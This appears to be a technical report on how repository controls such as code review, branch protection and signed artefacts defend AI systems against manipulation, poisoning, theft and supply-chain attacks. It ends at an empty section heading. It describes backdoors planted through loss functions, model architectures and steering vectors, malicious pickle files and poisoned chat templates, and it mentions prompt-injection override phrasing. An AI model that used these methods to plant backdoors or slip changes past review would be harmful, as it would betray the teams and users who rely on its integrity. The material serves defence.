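# Threats that source code management controls address in AI systems: model manipulation, data poisoning, model theft and insecure supply chains

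## Source code management, AI artefacts and the four threats

Source code management is how a team stores, reviews, tests and releases code. It centres on the repository, which holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. Software teams adopted it mainly so that several people could work on the same files without overwriting one another's changes, and so that they could return to an earlier version when a new one failed. It also helps with security, because an attacker often has to get a harmful change into the repository before it can reach the product, and a team that reviews every change there has a chance to stop it.

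AI systems fit this arrangement badly. A conventional program's behaviour follows from its code, but an AI model's behaviour also depends on its training data and its weights, the numbers it learns from that data. Developers usually store the data and weights outside the repository.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, catalogues security measures for cloud-based AI systems in its *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025). The catalogue sorts these measures partly by the threats they address. One measure, AIS-12, concerns source code management. Four of the Alliance's threat categories are most directly relevant to it: model manipulation, data poisoning, model theft and insecure supply chains.

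### How a repository records change

An invented example will help here and in later sections. A team of five at an online shop fine-tunes a customer-service model, which means that it downloads an existing language model and trains it further on the shop's own conversations with customers. The team's repository holds five files:

- a training script, the program that carries out the training;
- a configuration file, with settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights);
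- a data list, which names the forty files of conversations to train on;
- a dependency list, which names the outside software and the base model that the project relies on;
- a release job, the instructions that an automated service follows to build the product and put it online.

The team keeps these files in Git, the most widely used version control program. When a member saves a change, Git creates a commit, one recorded change to the repository. Git's documentation describes the parts. A "blob" holds the contents of one file. A "tree" stands for a folder and lists each item's name, its type and the ID of its contents. A commit contains the ID of the top-level tree, the ID of the commit before it (its parent), the names of the author and the committer, the times, and a message. Each ID is a hash of the object's type and contents: a short fingerprint which changes if the contents change.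 Leaving out some detail, the ID of the *n*th commit is

ID(*n*) = H( tree(*n*), ID(*n* − 1), author, committer, times, message )

where H is the hash function. The previous ID is one of the inputs, so each commit depends on the whole history behind it.

Suppose someone secretly alters the learning rate in a commit from March, sixty commits ago. This changes the ID of the configuration file's blob, which changes the IDs of the tree that lists the blob, the March commit and all sixty commits after it. Anyone who recorded the newest ID before the alteration can see that it no longer matches. Git's design document *Hash function transition* adds that signing a single ID authenticates everything the ID refers to.

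This makes the history tamper-evident but not tamper-proof. Someone with enough access can rewrite the history and point the project at the new version, and only people who kept an old ID or copy can tell that the IDs have changed. Git logs such moves, but each copy of a repository has its own log, which Git does not share with other copies. For this reason, FINOS's *MI-8 Version Control*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, treats the commit history as an audit trail that needs protection from unauthorised changes and deletion. The author's name is also weak evidence of who made a commit, because Git takes it from the settings on the author's computer without checking it. P-SSCRM's *E.1.2 Version control*, part of a framework for managing software supply chain risk, accordingly calls for accountability to an authenticated individual account. A hash also doesn't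 show whether a change is harmful, because Git generates IDs for all commits in the same way.

The chain is also only as secure as its hash function, as Corbet (2025) observes in *Git considers SHA-256, Rust, LLMs, and more*. Git has used SHA-1 from the beginning, and specialists increasingly regard it as insecure. An attacker might construct two different files with the same hash and swap one for the other. Git has been able to run repositories on a stronger function, SHA-256, since 2020, but repositories of the two kinds cannot yet exchange commits smoothly. The developer brian m. carlson, who has done almost all of the work on this problem, estimated in 2025 that solving it would take 200 to 400 patches, of which about 100 were done. Git's developers plan to make SHA-256 the default for new repositories in version 3.0, but have set no date for that release. SHA-1 was still the default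 in Git 2.56.0, released on 28 September 2026. For most teams, SHA-1's weakness is a smaller worry than the ones that follow, because an attacker who can get an ordinary commit accepted does not need to break a hash function.

### From a proposed change to a release

A branch in Git is a name that points to a commit, and the name moves forward as people add commits. Most projects have one main branch, from which they build the product. A member of the shop's team who wants to change the training script makes a separate branch, commits the change there and asks colleagues to merge it into the main branch. This request, which many hosting services call a pull request, shows the old and new lines side by side.

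Two checks normally happen at this point. In code review, someone other than the author examines the proposed change before the team accepts it. In static analysis, a program inspects the code without running it. It may search for risky patterns, such as a password written into a file, or compare the dependency list with a public register of known flaws. Static analysis differs from dynamic analysis, which runs the code and monitors its behaviour.

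Neither check works if the author can skip it. Hosting services therefore offer branch protection, rules that block changes to the main version unless they meet set conditions. Kosli's *Version Control* describes the conditions the software company applies to its own code. A merge needs at least one approval, or two under one of its branching strategies. The builds and tests must succeed, and no merge check may remain unresolved.

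After the merge, the release pipeline, a set of automated jobs, builds, tests, signs and publishes the product from its source. Under the heading "Always deploy from source control", NHS Wales' *Essential good practice checklist* asks its developers for a pipeline that builds all components and validates them with, for example, unit tests (small tests of single functions). This also matters for security, because if an engineer can also put a product online from a laptop, the review of the main branch covers only some of what customers use.

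### What an AI system consists of

An artefact is any file that an AI system is built from or consists of. DORA's *Version control*, from a research programme on software delivery, lists what conventionally belongs under version control: source code, scripts for testing and deployment, configuration, and the libraries and packages that the software depends on. For AI systems, the Australian Government's *Statement 7*, part of a technical standard for public agencies, adds training data, models and hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training). It requires agencies to apply version management throughout development.

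The table shows where the main artefacts usually sit.

| Artefact | What it determines | Usual place |
|---|---|---|
| Training and preprocessing code | How raw data becomes a trained model | Repository |
| Configuration | Training settings, file locations, choice of base model | Repository |
| Data list | Which data files go into training | Repository |
| Datasets | What the model learns from | Cloud storage or a data versioning tool |
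| Weights | How the finished model behaves | Cloud storage or a model registry |
| System prompt | The standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message | Repository, a database or a provider's web console |
| Evaluation code | Which tests a model must pass, and what counts as a pass | Repository, often with the test data elsewhere |
| Dependency list | Which outside software and models the project uses, and in which versions | Repository; the dependencies themselves come from public servers |
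| Release job | What the pipeline builds and where it publishes the result | Repository |

*Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy* (Burke, Capotondi and colleagues, 2024), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, gives a longer inventory. It includes the outside documents that some systems look up before they answer, as well as data cards and model cards, which are short files that describe where a dataset or model came from and who owns it. Software agents add the plan libraries and templates they work from. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises developers to protect the integrity of these in *3. Development-time threats*.

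Size explains most of the right-hand column. Git stores the full contents of a file each time somebody changes it. If the shop's model has 7 billion weights at two bytes each, its weights file is 14 gigabytes. Training changes nearly all of those weights, so ten training runs would add about 140 gigabytes to the repository, and everyone who makes an ordinary copy of it would have to download all of that. Teams therefore store such files elsewhere. The compliance site Standard Intelligence describes a common division, with code in Git, data in specialised tools such as DVC or LakeFS, and models in registries, which are catalogues of model versions. It describes the tools for versioning prompts as less mature.

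The repository then holds a pointer to the large file, such as an entry in the shop's data list. If the entry gives only a folder and filename, someone with access to the storage could replace the file's contents without changing the repository. If the list also gives each file's hash, and the training script rejects any file that does not match, a replacement fails unless someone changes the list as well. That change would be a commit, which colleagues could see. The same holds for weights and the base model.

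### What AIS-12 asks for

Version 1.1 of the AI Controls Matrix appeared in June 2026. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 control objectives in 18 domains. AIS-12, in the domain for application and interface security, is a single sentence calling for "source code management practices, such as version control, code review & static code analysis", with the practices "aligning with the SDLC process" (Cloud Security Alliance, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, 2026). The SDLC, or software development life cycle, is the sequence of stages from planning to maintenance.

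Under the more specific guidance beneath that sentence, all providers should assign roles and approval steps, write down their procedures, train their developers and review the policy at least once a year. They should also make peer review mandatory, run static analysis before deployment and keep an audit trail of changes. The guidance refers them to outside standards, including the secure development framework from NIST, the US standards institute. That framework has an AI supplement, SP 800-218A.

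The Alliance uses "model providers" to mean organisations that develop, train and distribute models, including fine-tuned ones. For them, the policy should cover the scripts for data preprocessing, training and evaluation. They should keep model code and datasets under version control, review training algorithms, and use static and dynamic analysis to find vulnerabilities such as insecure dependencies.

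The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* turn this into things an auditor can check. The auditor looks for protected branches, approvals traceable in the review records, and evidence that, before deployment, the provider fixed the problems found by static analysis. The auditor also samples commits and reads the pipeline's settings to see whether these enforce the checks.

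The implementation guidance puts datasets under version control, but the auditing guidance lists model code, preprocessing scripts, training pipelines and evaluation logic, and not datasets. This gap matters for data poisoning because a provider could satisfy an auditor on AIS-12 while its training data changed without any record. Neither document mentions weights or system prompts under this control. The matrix covers weights elsewhere. Bregkou lists their protection under a separate domain of 13 controls for model security, and the Cloud Security Alliance's guidance on a neighbouring control, AIS-11, recommends that model providers require signed artefacts to prevent tampering with weights.

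### The four threats

*CSA AI Controls Matrix*, a guide from the security vendor Tripwire, identifies nine threat areas in the matrix. Burke and colleagues also define nine, and four of their definitions are relevant here.

*Model manipulation* covers attempts to evade detection or to make a model produce inaccurate or misleading results. The examples given are forms of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process. Source code management can do little about prompt injection, because the text arrives when the model is already in use. It can do far more about manipulation through the code, configuration and files that define a model, and the rest of this report mainly uses the term in this narrower sense.

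*Data poisoning* is the manipulation of training data that causes a model to learn incorrect patterns or make biased predictions. The definition covers honest mistakes as well as malicious changes. The two look similar in a repository because mislabelled and sabotaged files are added in the same way.

Burke and colleagues define *model theft* as unauthorised access to a model or unauthorised replication of it. They add "distillation" in brackets, which strictly means training a second model on the first model's answers, but their definition also covers stealing a copy of the weights file.

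In an *insecure supply chain*, third-party components, dependencies or services bring vulnerabilities into the system. *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, includes data, infrastructure, models and applications in the AI supply chain. The base model that the shop's team downloaded is part of the chain under this definition, just as a software library is.

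The guidance on AIS-12 lists no threat categories, so the argument for linking the control to these four must be based on how each threat reaches a repository. A table of security measures from the research institute RAND provides some outside support for the link. It matches documenting and reviewing all changes to training datasets, model code and configurations with training data poisoning, supply chain vulnerabilities and model theft.

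Burke and colleagues also separate weaknesses from vulnerabilities. A weakness is a general limitation, for instance in the training data or in a model's design. A vulnerability is a specific instance in which an attacker can exploit a weakness, such as a coding error or a misconfiguration. The two categories overlap somewhat, because their examples of weaknesses include "vulnerabilities in model architectures". They also list attacks but don't define them; in ordinary usage, an attack is an attempt to exploit a vulnerability. In the shop's case, the weakness might be that the training script accepts whatever it finds at a listed location. The vulnerability would be that one of the forty locations is a folder to which a former contractor still has access. The attack takes place when the contractor replaces a file there. Removing the contractor's access closes the vulnerability but leaves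 the weakness, so the next badly protected folder will create a new vulnerability.

### Four conditions for stopping a harmful change

A repository control stops a given harmful change only if four conditions hold. These conditions are a working test devised here to compare the threats, and are not taken from any standard.

Source code management controls cover only changes that pass through the repository. If a contractor replaces a file of conversations in cloud storage, and the repository's data list gives only the file's location, the replacement creates no commit for anyone to review.

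**Recognition** means that a reviewer or a tool can see the harm. Suppose the contractor instead proposes adding a forty-first file to the data list. The reviewer sees one new line that looks like the forty above it, but the harm is in the file's conversations, which the pull request does not display. A later section examines how often reviewers and tools catch harmful changes in practice.

**Enforcement** means that nobody can get round a rule. The shop may require one approval for every merge but still let administrators push straight to the main branch in an emergency. Anyone who obtains an administrator's password can then push without approval too.

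**Correspondence** means that what runs comes from what the reviewers approved. A team may review its training script carefully while its release job publishes whichever weights file is newest in a shared folder. A file that somebody made on a laptop with a different script could then reach customers under the approved version number. Attestations address this gap by recording, in a signed statement, which source and build job produced an artefact.

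The control works only when all four conditions hold, so moderately good performance on each gives a mediocre result overall. If each condition held independently for nine in ten harmful changes, the control would stop about 66% of them (0.9⁴). Independence is a generous assumption when the attacker is an insider, because an engineer who maintains the release job may be able to defeat both enforcement and correspondence with the same permissions.

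A control that fails to stop a harmful change can still be useful afterwards. If the change passed through the repository, the history records the date it arrived and the account that merged it, and the team can restore the version before it. The history has no such record of changes made outside the repository.

Model theft only partly fits the test. A thief can copy the weights without altering anything, so there may be no change for a reviewer to stop. The four conditions apply to changes that make theft easier, such as a commit that contains the key to the storage holding the weights or makes that storage public. The team has to rely on limiting who can read the files to prevent the copying itself.

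## Model manipulation through training and serving code

Model manipulation fits the four conditions better than theft does, but only when the attacker has to change a stored file. Prompt injection, Burke and colleagues' example, usually doesn't change one. A customer of the online shop could get the customer-service model to approve a refund by telling it to ignore its instructions, and there would be no commit for a colleague to review.

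OWASP's *Input threats* accordingly places prompt injection among attacks that use crafted inputs to a deployed system. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) also gives it its own control, AIS-15, separate from source code management. Repository controls still help a little, because the shop's repository may hold the code that filters incoming messages or limits how large a refund the model can approve without a human. Reviewing that code can't stop the customer from sending the message, but a careless change to it would make an injection more damaging.

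A team can distinguish manipulation by code from manipulation by input by asking whether restoring every file to an earlier, trusted version would stop the behaviour. If a colleague had added a line to the system prompt telling the model to approve all refunds, restoring the old prompt would end the problem. If a customer's message had manipulated the model instead, the same message would work just as well on the restored version. In a backdoor attack, someone plants the behaviour by changing an artefact, and an input containing the trigger later activates it. Repository controls can prevent the change to the artefact, but they have no effect on the trigger.

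### A backdoor planted through the loss function

During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's output with the correct answer and computes a number called the loss, which is higher when the output is worse. It then computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Anyone who controls the loss calculation can therefore strongly influence what the model learns, even if all the training data is clean.

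*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) studies an attacker who can change only this calculation. The attacker knows the task, the possible model designs and the general kind of data. The attack is called blind because the attacker cannot see the training data, watch the code run or obtain the finished model.

For each batch of training examples, the altered code computes the ordinary loss on the main task, ℓ_main. It then makes copies of some examples, adds the trigger to them, gives them the labels that the attacker wants and computes a second loss on these, ℓ_backdoor. It returns a weighted sum of the two:

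ℓ = α₀ ℓ_main + α₁ ℓ_backdoor

The training program treats this sum as an ordinary loss and trains the model on both tasks at once. The altered examples exist only in memory and the data files never change, so a check of the files' hashes would find nothing wrong.

The attacker's difficulty lies in choosing the coefficients α₀ and α₁. If α₁ is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, ordinary accuracy falls and the team may notice. Someone who controlled the training could try several values, but a blind attacker cannot. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code therefore works out the coefficients during training, using an existing method called the multiple gradient descent algorithm. It looks for coefficients that are not negative, add up to 1 and make this quantity as small as possible:

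‖ α₀ ∇ℓ_main + α₁ ∇ℓ_backdoor ‖²

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of each loss. Take a toy model with two weights, in which the main loss has the gradient (1, 0) and the backdoor loss has the gradient (0, 2). The quantity is then α₀² + 4α₁², which is smallest when α₀ = 0.8 and α₁ = 0.2. The combined gradient is (0.8, 0.4). A small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate, since 1 × 0.8 = 2 × 0.4, and the steeper backdoor loss doesn't drown out the main one.

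Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the attack on several tasks. The figures below compare models trained with and without the altered code. "Backdoor accuracy" is how often the model gives the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present.

| Main task | Trigger | Planted behaviour | Main accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | Answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
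| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | Nine-pixel pattern | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | A toy in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Counting faces in a photo | One pixel | Identify four chosen people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
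| Judging whether a film review is positive | A name | Always answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

Accuracy on the main task never fell by more than 0.4 percentage points, so a team that tested only that task would have had little reason for suspicion. The face-counting result is the lowest in the last column but perhaps the most worrying, because the altered code gave an apparently harmless model a second function that invades privacy. Any review that mentioned the director Ed Wood would trigger the film-review backdoor, so the attacker didn't need to tamper with an input.

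The automatic balancing may matter less than Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest. On the number-reading task, they also tried fixed, equal coefficients, which gave a main accuracy of 94.5% and between 93% and 94% on the two planted tasks. Automatic balancing gave 96.0% and slightly over 95%. They describe the gain in main accuracy as at least 3%, but by these figures it is about 1.6 percentage points. Fixed coefficients worked nearly as well here, so a defender shouldn't count on a poorly balanced attack failing.

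According to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, manual code review was the only defence at the time against malicious code in open-source machine learning frameworks. The tests in three of the most popular repositories checked the dimensions of the loss but not its value. Several tools existed for finding backdoors in finished models or suppressing them during training, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack evaded a representative of each main type. These tools were also meant for people who distrusted their data or whoever had trained their model, so a team that trained its own model on its own data had no obvious reason to run them.

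Their proposed defence uses the computational graph, the record of operations leading from the input to the loss, which the training framework needs to compute gradients. The backdoor loss requires an extra pass through the model, which adds operations to the graph. An expert would examine and sign the legitimate program's graph. The training program would then compare its own graph with the signed one at every step, because the model can learn a backdoor even if the malicious code runs in only some steps.

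This defence assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code, not the trusted graph. That is doubtful if the graph and the program that checks it are in the same repository as the loss code, under the same permissions. The expert also has to approve a new graph whenever the team legitimately changes its loss function. Still, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov knew of no efficient way for malicious loss code to train the backdoor and keep the model accurate without changing the graph. The attack's extra passes also lengthen training and use more memory, but a team could spot this only if it knew how much time and memory its training runs normally take.

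### Later attacks on training code

The 2020 experiments showed that the attack was possible, but not how well it would work on a current language model. They used small models, the largest language model among them having 82 million weights, compared with 7 billion in the shop's model.

Other researchers have since planted backdoors through several other parts of the code. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) lists data samplers, which choose the order of the training examples; augmentation routines, which make varied copies of them; quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save space; and the compilers that prepare a model to run on particular hardware. The sampler attack is especially relevant to repository controls because it changes no examples or labels. It plants the backdoor purely by arranging clean data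 in a particular order, so a team could verify the hash of every data file and still train a backdoored model.

Altered training code can also leak data. In federated learning, participants keep their data on their own machines and share only model updates. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) describes how a malicious server that supplies the training code could alter it to reconstruct participants' data from those updates.

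Teams can't rely on finding such changes in the finished model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, concludes that analysing the weights is much less effective on large models and that nobody can yet remove a known backdoor with certainty.

### Backdoors in the model's structure

A model's architecture consists of its layers, their order and how they connect. Developers define it in code. A team that retrains a model from scratch discards the old weights but normally keeps the architecture, including any backdoor in it.

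In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues built a backdoor of this kind for image classifiers. They added a connection from the input image to a late layer of the model. A fixed calculation on this connection gives a value close to zero for most images and a very large value for an image with a small black-and-white checkerboard in the corner. One part of the calculation responds to white pixels and another to black pixels, and the results are multiplied together, so a plain white area doesn't trigger the backdoor. The large value overwhelms the later layers, and the model's answer becomes no better than a guess. Retraining doesn't change the calculation because it contains no learned weights.

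They compared the architectural backdoor with two older attacks, one that poisons the training data and one that edits the weights by hand. On a task with ten categories, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, all three worked if the victim used the model as supplied. With the trigger present, accuracy was 10.0% for the architectural backdoor, 10.1% for data poisoning and 19.6% for edited weights. They then reset the weights and retrained the models to recognise celebrities' faces. The older attacks no longer worked, but the architectural backdoor still cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of chance.

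This first version slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the attacker couldn't choose which wrong answer the model gave. Langford and colleagues removed both limitations by building logic gates out of common operations that have no learned weights. With enough gates, an attacker can detect any chosen pattern. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, cites a success rate of 96.2% for such a backdoor after complete retraining on clean images. A backdoor placed in the weights succeeded less than 2% of the time after the same retraining.

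More recently, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, extended the idea to models that process both images and text. Their change to the model fits in one line:

h′(x) = h(x) + s · T(x)

Here x is the input and h(x) is the model's internal state at a chosen layer. T(x) is 1 if the input contains the trigger word and 0 otherwise, and s is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the internal state towards the behaviour the attacker wants. It is the difference between the model's average internal states on two sets of prompts, one with that behaviour and one without it. Without the trigger, the added term is zero and the model gives exactly its normal output, so a test on ordinary inputs cannot reveal the change. The attack corrupted answers to questions about images, introduced harmful content into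 generated pictures and skewed search rankings.

The numbers in s are stored in the weights file, where they look like any other numbers, but the instruction to add them when a certain word appears must be in the model's definition. A diff, the line-by-line comparison that a reviewer sees in a pull request, can therefore expose an architectural backdoor that an inspection of the weights would miss. The commit must add either a new path from the input or a condition on the input. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest that a team could reject architectures with the direct connection from input to output that their backdoor needs. Such a rule would need careful wording because, as Childress and colleagues note, many harmless designs also contain connections that skip layers.

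A diff is much less useful without a trusted earlier version to compare with. If the shop's team copies a whole architecture from a public site in one commit, every line is new. Comparing it with the published design may not show whether someone has tampered with it, either. Langford and colleagues found that the version of ResNet18, a standard image model, on a widely used site differs from both the original design and a popular community version. Even when developers in their study could see the code, they identified backdoored components as suspicious only 37% of the time.

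Source review also misses backdoors that are added after the review. Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, an attack in which a compromised compiler inserts the hidden branch while converting the model into a form that can run. The backdoor is in the compiled model but not in the source code, so the attack violates correspondence, one of the four conditions.

It is unclear how common architectural backdoors are outside laboratories. Childress and colleagues report that a scanner from the security company Protect AI examined about 4.47 million model versions on the public site Hugging Face and raised 352,000 findings of various kinds. Some were structures resembling architectural backdoors, but no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger one, so the survey treats them as suspicious rather than confirmed attacks.

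### Configuration, system prompts and the Grok case

People can also manipulate a model without changing its training program or architecture. Changing one line in the shop's configuration file could replace the base model or point the training script to a different data folder. FINOS therefore asks teams to keep application settings and other configuration files under version control alongside source code. The case for putting system prompts under version control is at least as strong, because a changed system prompt can alter every customer's answers within minutes, whereas a changed loss function has no effect until the team trains and releases another model.

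In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. According to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, somebody had changed the system prompt without authorisation and instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) dates the change to the early hours of 14 May. xAI said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

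xAI reversed the change and announced three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for hosting code, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without a review. And, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported, it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

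If xAI's account is accurate, the failure was in enforcement. The company already had a review process for prompts, and a reviewer would have had a good chance of questioning the change because, unlike a backdoor in a loss function, it was a plain-language instruction to take a particular line on a political question. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored certain sources, so the May incident was at least the second time that somebody had got a prompt change into use without proper approval.

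The extra checks therefore address the failure most directly. Publishing the prompts lets many more people examine them, but it doesn't prevent anyone from changing the prompt that Grok uses. If Grok loads its prompt from an internal database, the live prompt could also differ from the copy on GitHub. A release job that takes the prompt only from the reviewed repository, combined with permissions that stop staff from editing the live copy, would prevent this mismatch. The monitoring team can help end an incident sooner but can't prevent one.

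### Accidental errors

Burke and colleagues define model manipulation in terms of "attempts", which implies intent. They put software bugs in a different category, model failure. Yet they count honest mistakes as data poisoning, so whether a mistake falls under a threat that AIS-12 is meant to address could depend on whether it was made in a data file or in the code that reads the file. The distinction between mistakes and deliberate manipulation is of little use to someone reviewing a change, because a wrong line in a loss function has the same effect on the model whether its author was careless or malicious.

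Each conversation in the shop's training data contains a customer's messages and an employee's replies. The model should learn to write only the replies, so the training script computes the loss only on the employee's words. If a team member accidentally made the script use the customer's words instead, it would run without an error message and the loss would fall steadily, but the model would learn to write like a customer.

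A test that checks the value of the loss would catch this fault, but a test of the kind that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found in popular repositories would pass, because the loss is still a single number, as it should be. Suppose the test uses a conversation with one customer word, to which the model assigns a probability of 0.5, and one employee word, to which it assigns 0.25. The loss for a word is usually the negative logarithm of its probability, so the correct answer is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, but the faulty script gives −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Such a test takes a few minutes to write and less than a second to run. It also avoids a problem that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov raise about testing whole training runs, which is that the results vary with the hardware and with random effects in the operating system.

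This test would miss some mistakes. Suppose the team later uses reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program scores the model's replies and the model learns to earn higher scores. The reward code gives a point whenever a customer stops writing, because its author assumes that the problem has been solved. But customers also stop writing when they give up. The code does what its author intended, so a test by the same author would pass. A colleague who knows the customers might object during review, but only if the review covers the purpose of the change as well as the code. Otherwise, the team will discover the fault only when somebody reads the trained model's replies.

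Unintended differences can also last a long time in public code. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that open-source projects contain several definitions of the same standard image models, with subtle differences that keep their performance from matching the published results. They believe these differences are not malicious. The models still train and give reasonable answers, so someone running ordinary tests would see no reason to correct the differences.

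A model can develop faults even when its training code is correct. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which models develop by learning false shortcuts from their training data. For example, a model may associate cows with grass because most pictures of cows show them in fields. An attacker could exploit this association much like a planted backdoor, and no diff of the training code can reveal it.

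### A changed loss function in the shop's repository

Suppose someone steals the password of one of the shop's five team members and adds a second term to the loss function. The term trains the model to approve a refund whenever a message contains a certain phrase. For the team to stop this change, the four conditions would have to hold.

Source code management controls cover a change to the loss function if the function is part of a training script in the repository. But many teams don't write their own loss functions. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that one popular library, transformers, calculated the loss inside the code of each model. If a team relied on such a library, an attacker could change the loss function there, and the team's own diff would show only a new version number in the dependency list.

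This attack is easier to recognize than poisoned data because the pull request shows the entire harmful change. A reviewer can find it by asking why the script now creates extra training examples. However, legitimate loss functions often have several terms too, and the attacker can describe the new one as an improvement to accuracy. The test with a known value would help, since an extra term changes the result, but an attacker who can read the test can write code that behaves normally under it. In one of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, the malicious code ran only after the loss had fallen below a set level, which a brief test early in training would never reach.

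Branch protection enforces the review requirement, so an attacker with the stolen password can propose the change but cannot approve it alone. An exemption for administrators would remove this protection, and in a team of five the person who maintains the training script is quite likely an administrator. In the Grok case, a review process existed, but somebody still had a way around it.

A model corresponds to the reviewed code only if the training job ran the script that the team reviewed, not an engineer's uncommitted version of it. Nobody can check this afterwards by recovering the loss function from the weights. Retraining from the reviewed script wouldn't settle the question either, because two runs of the same script can produce different weights through random variation. The team therefore needs evidence recorded during training. The job can provide it by fetching the script from the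 main branch itself, refusing uncommitted changes and recording the commit's ID alongside the hash of the weights it produces. That record identifies only the team's own code. If an attacker has altered the library that calculates the loss, the job will record the right commit for a backdoored model, unless it also records and checks the exact contents of every dependency.

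## Model files that contain hidden code or altered weights

The shop's largest dependency is its base model, which the team downloads as a set of files. Recording the files' exact contents shows which model the team used, but not whether it is safe. Some of the files may contain code that runs on the team's computers, and the weights may contain a backdoor. Reviewers and tools have a fair chance of recognising harmful code but are much less likely to recognise harmful weights.

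### How a model file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and many developers use it for models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pickle file as a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object. The loader runs them in order and keeps the unfinished parts on a stack. Most instructions do something simple, such as adding an item to a list. Others import a function and call it with values from the file. A legitimate model file might use these to call the function that turns raw bytes into a table of weights. An attacker can use the same instructions to call a function that runs operating system commands.

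The commands run with the permissions of whoever loads the model, usually before the model answers any questions. The shop's training job has a key to the storage that holds customers' conversations, so commands hidden in a malicious base model could copy those conversations as soon as the job opened the file.

Safer formats exist, but pickle remains common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%). The most popular of these models, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

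One defence is a loader that permits only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has used such a loader by default since version 2.6. But harmless models sometimes need functions that are not on the list. PickleBall, a research tool that builds a list for each library, blocked all 84 malicious models in its evaluation but also rejected 51 of 252 harmless ones.

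Code can also arrive openly, as Python files stored beside the weights. Developers include these files when the standard libraries don't support a model's architecture. The model's configuration file names them, and the loader runs them if the user has turned on the setting to trust remote code. Reviewers can read these files like any other source code, but the publisher can change them after the review unless the team copies them into its own repository or pins the download to a specific commit.

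A chat template is a less obvious kind of program that converts a conversation into the exact text a language model reads, for example by marking where each speaker's turn begins. GGUF, a format popular for running language models on one's own computer, stores the template in the same file as the weights. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) explains that common GGUF programs run the template in a restricted environment, from which the usual attacks cannot reach the operating system. But a template can still add instructions that the user never sees, and an AI agent with permission to run commands might follow them.

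Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* tested this attack on 18 models and four programs for running them. Average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger phrase was present, and performance didn't measurably change without it. The files also passed every automated scan on Hugging Face. Pillar Security sells protection against such attacks, but the November 2026 cases described below show that attackers do use poisoned templates.

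### What safetensors removes

The safetensors format stores only the weights and a description of their names, types and shapes. It has no instruction for calling a function, so loading a file cannot run code the way loading a pickle can. Its loader also rejects a file unless the described weights fill it exactly, which leaves no room for a program after the last weight. The format does not reduce the risk from the other parts of a downloaded model.

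| Part of a downloaded model | Possible harm | Does safetensors prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a pickle file | Run commands during loading | Yes |
| Extra bytes after the weights | Store a hidden program | Yes |
| Bundled Python files | Run commands if the user trusts remote code | No |
| Chat template | Adds hidden instructions to conversations | No |
| Values of the weights | Contain a backdoor | No |

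Safetensors does make the template easier to review, because publishers store it in a separate text file. A pull request can show changes to that file line by line. If the template is inside a GGUF file, Git normally shows only that the binary file has changed. A team that uses GGUF could extract the template, keep it in the repository and have the release job use that copy.

### The November 2026 cases on Hugging Face

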